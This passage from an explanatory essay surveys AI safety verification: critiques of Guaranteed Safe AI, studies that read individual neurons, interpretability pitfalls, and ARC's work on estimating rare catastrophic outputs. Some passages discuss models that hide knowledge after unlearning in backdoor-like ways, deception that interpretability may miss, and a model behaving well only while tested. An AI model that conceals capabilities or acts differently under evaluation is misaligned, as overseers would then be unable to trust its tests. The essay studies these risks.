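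Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the first two components. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the framework to structural engineers' methods for modelling forces and estimating tolerances, which are useful but aim for much weaker guarantees. Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to build the model.

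The Standard Model of particle physics does provide such rules for everything in daily life, as a reply in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* points out. But it doesn't provide a usable world model, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a single living cell from the equations for its particles, let alone the effect of an email on its reader. A better reply is that the world model does not have to be perfect, because engineers can monitor the surroundings for signs that it is wrong and switch the AI to a safe mode when they find some. This works if the signs appear in time and a safe mode exists, but an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a warehouse robot can.

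*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, names Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive criticisms. The results so far support the defenders on narrow systems such as power grids and collision avoidance, and the critics on general-purpose AI, where the specification is already a problem. Even for narrow systems, a proof can depend on details of the world model, as it did for the pendulum controller.

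### Reading individual neurons

The small network was easy to explain because it has few parts and each has a clear function. Until recently, most researchers doubted that the parts of large models had clear functions too. In one image classifier, a well-known neuron (a single unit of the network) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that networks save space by representing unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied its units instead of the original neurons.

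In 2026, several teams argued for returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons break its calculations into pieces about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He split each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into two halves, its positive and its negative activity, and counted them separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

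Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs have actually added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested whether such descriptions predict how neurons respond. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They count as understanding in the sense defined above because they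 correctly predict responses to inputs that nobody had tried.

The descriptions are less exact about how strongly a neuron fires. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. An error of that size in one neuron may be harmless, but Gross and colleagues' proofs show what can happen when small errors combine in unknown ways.

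Anthropic published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about a Gospel. These subjects look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

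In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods seem to have hidden the knowledge instead, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A developer who tested only the model's answers would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

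Other researchers question how far these results go. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion weights, needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have clearer parts and still be harder to understand as a whole, because many more parts work together at once.

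The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one of interpretability's original aims was to anticipate problems in situations nobody expected. A description can fit a neuron well on ordinary text and still miss a rare role. Tigges and colleagues found such a case, a "Colorado" neuron that occasionally deals with tornadoes.

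### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Researchers can also find patterns that are not there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain activity that matched the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a random alternative, as Tigges and colleagues did when they compared neurons with random directions in the network's activity. A compact proof gives stronger protection, because a false explanation would lead to a poor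 bound.

Even accurate explanations may not show that a model is safe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can show that a model has bad aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". Attacks on image classifiers have the same limitation. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception.

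In the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one commenter suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replied in 2025 that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. The neuron studies have since produced better descriptions, but nobody has yet built a working model out of them.

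In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to concentrate on directly solving particular safety problems. The neuron results, published about a year later, make reverse-engineering whole models look more realistic, but they leave open Nanda's question about proving that something is absent.

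### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, is trying to avoid compounding errors and the limits of human understanding. It wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to show up in a test. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents this as a response to the weaknesses of adversarial training.

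ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows the possible gain with an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is:

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the structure could measure each event separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. But this relies on the events being independent. If they always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, so the estimate has to be based on knowledge of how the model works.

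ARC requires that its estimators never extrapolate from tried inputs to untried ones. Suppose a network returned 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A sampling method would estimate its average output as 1. An ARC estimator that started from an estimate of 0 would include the 100 known outputs but leave its estimate for all other inputs at 0, unless it had an explanation of why the network returns 1. This rule is meant to guard against a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested.

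ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets such an estimator match sampling. Given the computing time of N random runs, the estimator's typical error would be no larger than the error from averaging those runs. ARC expects the estimator to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The explanation would be for a computer to use, and people might find it as incomprehensible as the network.

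The estimates are not proofs. One of ARC's methods carries averages, spreads and correlations through a network, instead of the ranges used in bound propagation, and assumes that whatever it has not accounted for behaves like unrelated noise. Gross and colleagues suggested this kind of relaxation as a way to avoid compounding errors. It gives much tighter estimates, but they can be badly wrong if the unexplained parts are related.

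So far, the method works on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, where training is the inductive step still to come. Results on trained models are more modest. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how often small transformers, with one to four layers, produce a particular rare token. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity did better than plain sampling, but the best methods sampled more heavily from inputs likely to produce the token, which is close to the search used in adversarial training.

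In a 2026 research overview, ARC acknowledges that it has not fully understood any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining which outcomes count as good. ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. ARC is offering more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimators, according to jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running*.

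ARC also expects that finished weights will sometimes be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and someone could scramble a neural network this way. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this with its own models, but not a customer who receives only the finished weights.
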